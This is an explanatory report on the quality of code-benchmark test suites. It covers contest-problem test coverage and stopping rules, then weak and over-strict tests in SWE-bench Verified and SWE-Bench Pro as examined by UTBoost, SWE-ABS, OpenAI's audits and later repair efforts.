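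The overlap between two independent sets of tests gives a simpler estimate of how many wrong programs there are. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many in a second catch have marks. In Xie and colleagues' audit, Codex found 589 wrong programs. The four other agents together found 776, and Codex also found 459 of these, or 59%. If Codex found 59% of all the wrong programs, there would be about 1,000 in total, some 90 more than the 906 that the agents confirmed. This estimate is probably too low, because errors that are easy for one agent to find tend to be easy for the others, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

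### When to stop

Fuzzing tools often stop when coverage no longer grows. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) mentions a variant, Green Fuzzing, that tracks only the coverage of code likely to contain a vulnerability. Coverage is a weak signal for contest problems, because when a programmer forgets a case, the solution has no code for that case to cover.

A builder might instead stop when the suite rejects every known wrong program. As with AetherCode's suites, a perfect score means little if the builder used those programs to choose the tests, so the builder should measure the score on a random sample of wrong programs held out from test selection. If the suite rejects all 100 programs in such a sample, its true negative rate on programs of that kind is at least 97%, with 95% confidence. To show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the suite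 must reject all of about 300 held-out programs.

Even this says nothing about errors that no test has ever hit, because a program whose error nobody has found carries the label "correct". To look for those, the builder has to test the accepted programs. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Run the whole suite on all the known wrong programs, including those set aside, and fill in the kill matrix.
2. For every program that only one or two tests kill, add several varied inputs of the same kind.
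3. Have a person or a model that hasn't seen the suite write about 50 new tests, and run them on a random sample of accepted programs.
4. Check each failure with a validator and a trustworthy oracle. If any program is really wrong, add the tests that exposed it, along with similar ones, and return to step 1.
5. Stop when a round with a new author and a new sample exposes nothing.

The last round gives stronger evidence when it tests a larger sample. If new tests break none of 300 randomly chosen accepted programs, then with 95% confidence they would break at most 1% of all accepted programs. Codex found 59% of the wrong programs that the other agents found. If the new tests find the same share of all wrong programs, at most about 1.7% of the accepted programs are wrong. With a sample of 30, the same calculation gives 16%. Both limits are too low if some errors are hard for every available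 method to find.

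## Testing repairs to whole code repositories

Much of the programming that AI agents now do is unlike a contest problem, because they change a few files in a large existing project. The best-known benchmark for this is SWE-bench, released in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that someone posted about one of 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project as it was before the developers fixed the problem. After the agent has changed the code, the benchmark runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen:

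- Tests that fail on the old code and pass after the developers' own fix, which is the reference solution.
- Regression tests that pass both before and after that fix, to check that the rest of the project still works.

A repair has to pass both sets of tests. The first set comes from the pull request in which the developers submitted their fix. They wrote these tests to confirm that one change worked, whereas a contest setter writes tests to reject every wrong program. An issue is also much vaguer than a contest problem, and may describe only a symptom without defining the legal inputs or the right result. The tests can therefore miss cases that the developers' fix happens to handle, and they can reject a correct repair that differs from that fix.

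OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* named over-specific tests as a fault in 2024. To remove tasks with such tests, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. A later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Each of its tasks adds written requirements to the problem statement (Dan, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026).

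### UTBoost's extra tests

The plotting library Seaborn can fit a curve to points with coordinates x and y, and someone filed an issue asking for it to handle missing values. An agent's repair removed the missing values from x and y separately, then reported an error if the two lists had different lengths. It passed the original test, in which both x and y had missing values. But suppose x is 1, 2, missing, 4 and y is 2, 4, 6, 8. Three x-values and four y-values remain, so the repair stops with an error instead of leaving out the third point.

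Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found this error with a system that writes extra tests:

1. GPT-4o reads the issue, the original tests and a list of the project's files, and picks the three files where new tests seem most useful.
2. It narrows the choice to particular functions or classes, and then to particular lines.
3. It writes tests for that place, along with the code they need to import.
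4. UTBoost runs the tests on the reference fix and on agents' repairs that passed the original suite. If the results differ, it flags the task.
5. Two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were really too weak.

Researchers found 26 under-tested tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 repairs that passed the original tests for these tasks, and new tests showed that 92 of them were wrong.

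The researchers also found that 79 wrong repairs had passed because SWE-bench parsed test results incorrectly. It extracts the results from a text log, and when a test's entry covered two lines, it could record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Correcting this changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks. Almost as many wrong repairs passed because of parsing errors as because of missing tests. The two groups overlap slightly and together contain 169 wrong repairs.

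The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. After Amazon's agent lost seven tasks and devlo lost three, the two were tied at 53.6%.

### SWE-ABS and deliberately wrong repairs

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, describe a stronger system, which looks for untested code and then attacks the tests:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference fix and the original tests, and writes more tests.
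2. It reviews them for details that only the reference fix would match, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes those tests more general.
3. Program slicing finds the code that is connected to the fix. If none of the tests run some of that code, the model writes tests that do.
4. The model changes the reference fix into a plausible but wrong repair that still passes the original tests.
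5. If this wrong repair also passes the new tests, the model writes another test that rejects it and accepts the reference fix.

Slicing starts from the lines the fix changed. It follows their variables backwards to the lines that set them and forwards to the lines that use them, staying within the same function or class. If a fix changes the line `limit = size - 1`, the slice would include an earlier line that sets `size` and a later one that compares a counter with `limit`, but not a line that prints a heading.

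The wrong repairs reveal gaps in the tests that measuring coverage can't. One issue asked the astronomy library Astropy to accept commands in a certain file format in upper or lower case. The word "NO", which marks a missing value, also had to work in any mix of upper and lower case. The reference fix converts each word to capitals before comparing it with "NO". The model's wrong repair accepts only "NO" and "no", the only spellings in the existing tests, so a test with "No" catches the error.

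The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 passing repairs by the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified. They count a task as strengthened if its new tests reject at least one of these repairs:

| Tests added | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first extra tests | 190 | 10.34 |
| With tests guided by slicing | 198 | 11.30 |
| With tests provoked by wrong repairs | 251 | 14.56 |

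The full system strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the 500 tasks and rejected 2,184 repairs, or 19.78%. Most of the effect came from showing GPT-5 the reference fix and asking for more tests. Slicing added little, which is consistent with the weak results for coverage in the second section. Using the wrong repairs strengthened the tests for another 53 tasks.

The leading agent, TRAE, dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. The new leader scored 65.40%. On the same repairs, UTBoost's tests strengthened only 10 tasks, perhaps partly because it used an older model.

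SWE-ABS also strengthened the tests for 97 (64.7%) of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had solved. SWE-Bench Pro was much harder for agents at the time, but its tests were no better at rejecting wrong repairs.

### Whether SWE-ABS also rejects correct repairs

To guard against tests that are too strict, SWE-ABS requires the reference fix to pass every new test, in addition to the review in step 2. Three language models also vote on which of the model's altered fixes behave exactly like the reference. If one of those fixes fails a test, the model loosens the test. In a sample of 100 altered fixes, the vote agreed with human judgment on 98.

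The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that, despite these safeguards, 53 still had tests tied to the reference fix. One task was to fix a crash in the testing tool pytest when displaying certain binary data. The developers' fix displays a shortened version of at most 42 characters, and the SWE-ABS tests required that limit. The issue doesn't mention a limit, and the function the developers used allows 240 characters by default, so a repair that kept the default would stop the crash but fail the test.

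The harmless variants are a weak safeguard because the model makes them by editing the reference fix, so they usually share its arbitrary choices. One example in the paper differs from the reference only by a missing comment. A correct repair written independently would be a better check.

The researchers corrected or removed the faulty tests in the 53 tasks before calculating the final results. They also report the results without those tasks, so we can separate the two groups:

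| Tasks | Number | Strengthened | Repairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No over-strict new tests found | 447 | 206 | 1,683 |
| Over-strict new tests corrected by hand | 53 | 45 | 501 |

Even after correction, the tests for the 53 tasks reject about 9.5 repairs per task, compared with 3.8 for the other tasks. The original tests for these 53 may have been unusually weak, or some of the new tests may still be too strict. Leaving out all 53 would lower the share of rejected repairs from 19.78% to 15.2%, so the main finding doesn't depend on them.

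The paper calls 53 of 500 tasks a false-negative rate of 10.6%. But Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this is a share of tasks, not the share of correct repairs that the tests reject. Nobody has measured the share of correct repairs rejected for SWE-ABS. The researchers examined 100 rejected repairs, but they sorted them by type of error and had no category for correct ones.

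Even the paper's opening example is debatable. The issue was a request to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. SWE-ABS added a test with a password that isn't a string, and 25 repairs failed it because they didn't convert the password to one. The reference fix does convert it, but the request was only to change how the password is passed.

People often can't tell whether a repair that behaves differently from the reference fix is wrong. Wu and colleagues discuss PatchDiff, an earlier tool that compared 877 passing repairs with the reference fixes and found that 260 behaved differently. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but were uncertain about the other 51.

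### OpenAI's audits of over-strict tests

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One issue asked the code checker pylint to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a repair that uses another name fails before any test runs.
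- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task didn't ask for. A pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the task described only one. The tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 362 unaudited tasks may include more, though probably at a lower rate, since o3 usually solved them.

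Overly strict tests can also favor models that have memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. For one task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then examined these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

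The faults included tests that were too strict or too weak, and task descriptions that were vague or misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space when the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Both figures are far below the 64.7% of sampled tasks for which SWE-ABS strengthened the tests. OpenAI looked only at tasks its filter had flagged and counted only faults serious enough to break a task, while SWE-ABS counts a task if even one repair that passed the original tests fails a new one. Some of those new tests may also be too strict, since the manual inspection covered only SWE-bench Verified.

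Dan and colleagues later reviewed all 731 tasks and recorded the main defect in each. In 141 tasks (19%), the tests required something that the instructions didn't state, and in 34 (5%) the tests were too weak. The second figure is probably too low, because the reviewers looked for weak tests mainly by reading the tasks, not by running new tests on passing repairs.

### How much over-strict tests lower scores

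*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to review each task's description and tests. The method flagged a task if both models reported that a reasonable correct repair could fail the tests. On tasks that people had already assessed, it caught 89% of those with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

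One flagged issue says that a Django form for choosing dates shouldn't crash when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't say what to return. A repair that returns what the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, also stops the crash.

A model then loosened the tests of the flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of 2,186 repairs that had failed only the tests for the fix, 61% passed the loosened tests. Loosening a test also lets some wrong repairs through, so Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the repairs that had failed those tests, 29% then passed. The difference suggests that many of the flagged tests were rejecting correct repairs.

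If all the newly accepted repairs were correct, each of the 30 best agents would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, with a median of 45. SWE-ABS removed about 73 on average. The two errors therefore partly cancel out in an agent's overall score. However, both figures depend on models' judgments, and the gain is an upper limit.

### Why more tests can make a vague task worse

Adding a test can reduce the number of repairs that pass, but never increase it. In a contest problem, the new test won't reject a correct program as long as the input is legal and the judge accepts every right answer. In a repository task, the issue may not determine the right answer. The test writer then takes the answer from the reference fix, and the test requires every other repair to make the same choice as the developer who wrote that fix.

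A test suite rejects more correct repairs with each detail it checks that the issue leaves open. Suppose a correct repair has a 90% chance of matching the reference fix on any one such detail. A suite that checks one detail rejects 10% of correct repairs, and a suite that checks five unrelated details rejects 41%. Requiring the reference fix to pass every new test doesn't prevent this, because the reference fix always matches itself.

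A better method is to take the requirements from the task description and use the reference fix only to check the resulting tests. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) does this with one agent that looks for requirements a repair may have missed and writes tests for them. The reference fix must pass each test, and a second agent discards any test that checks for something the description doesn't require. On five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, 1,545 of 4,487 repairs that had passed the benchmarks' own tests (34.4%) failed the remaining new ones. The second agent can still misjudge what a vague description implies, so some of the rejected repairs may be correct.

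New tests also need to be run on correct repairs other than the reference. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides 619 tasks for evaluating test-writing systems in this way. According to Wu and colleagues, the best system wrote tests that distinguished the old code from the reference fix on 59.29% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every sampled correct repair and rejected every wrong one on only 9.21% of tasks. However, the benchmark's labels come from the official tests, so they contain some of the errors described above.

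The other remedy is to make the description more precise. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026, Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks. In one task, the instructions said to use an application's folder name, so two agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. To check each edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new text. The edit stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

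The team repaired 391 tasks, counting changes to the grading software for individual tasks, and dropped 89. The best agent solves 99.4% of the remaining 642. The engineers dropped nearly all the tasks whose tests they found too weak and added only a single check to the rest. In one dropped task, a function meant to read stored data could pass even if it always reported finding nothing. A repair that passes V2 can therefore still be wrong in ways that neither the original developers nor the reviewers noticed.
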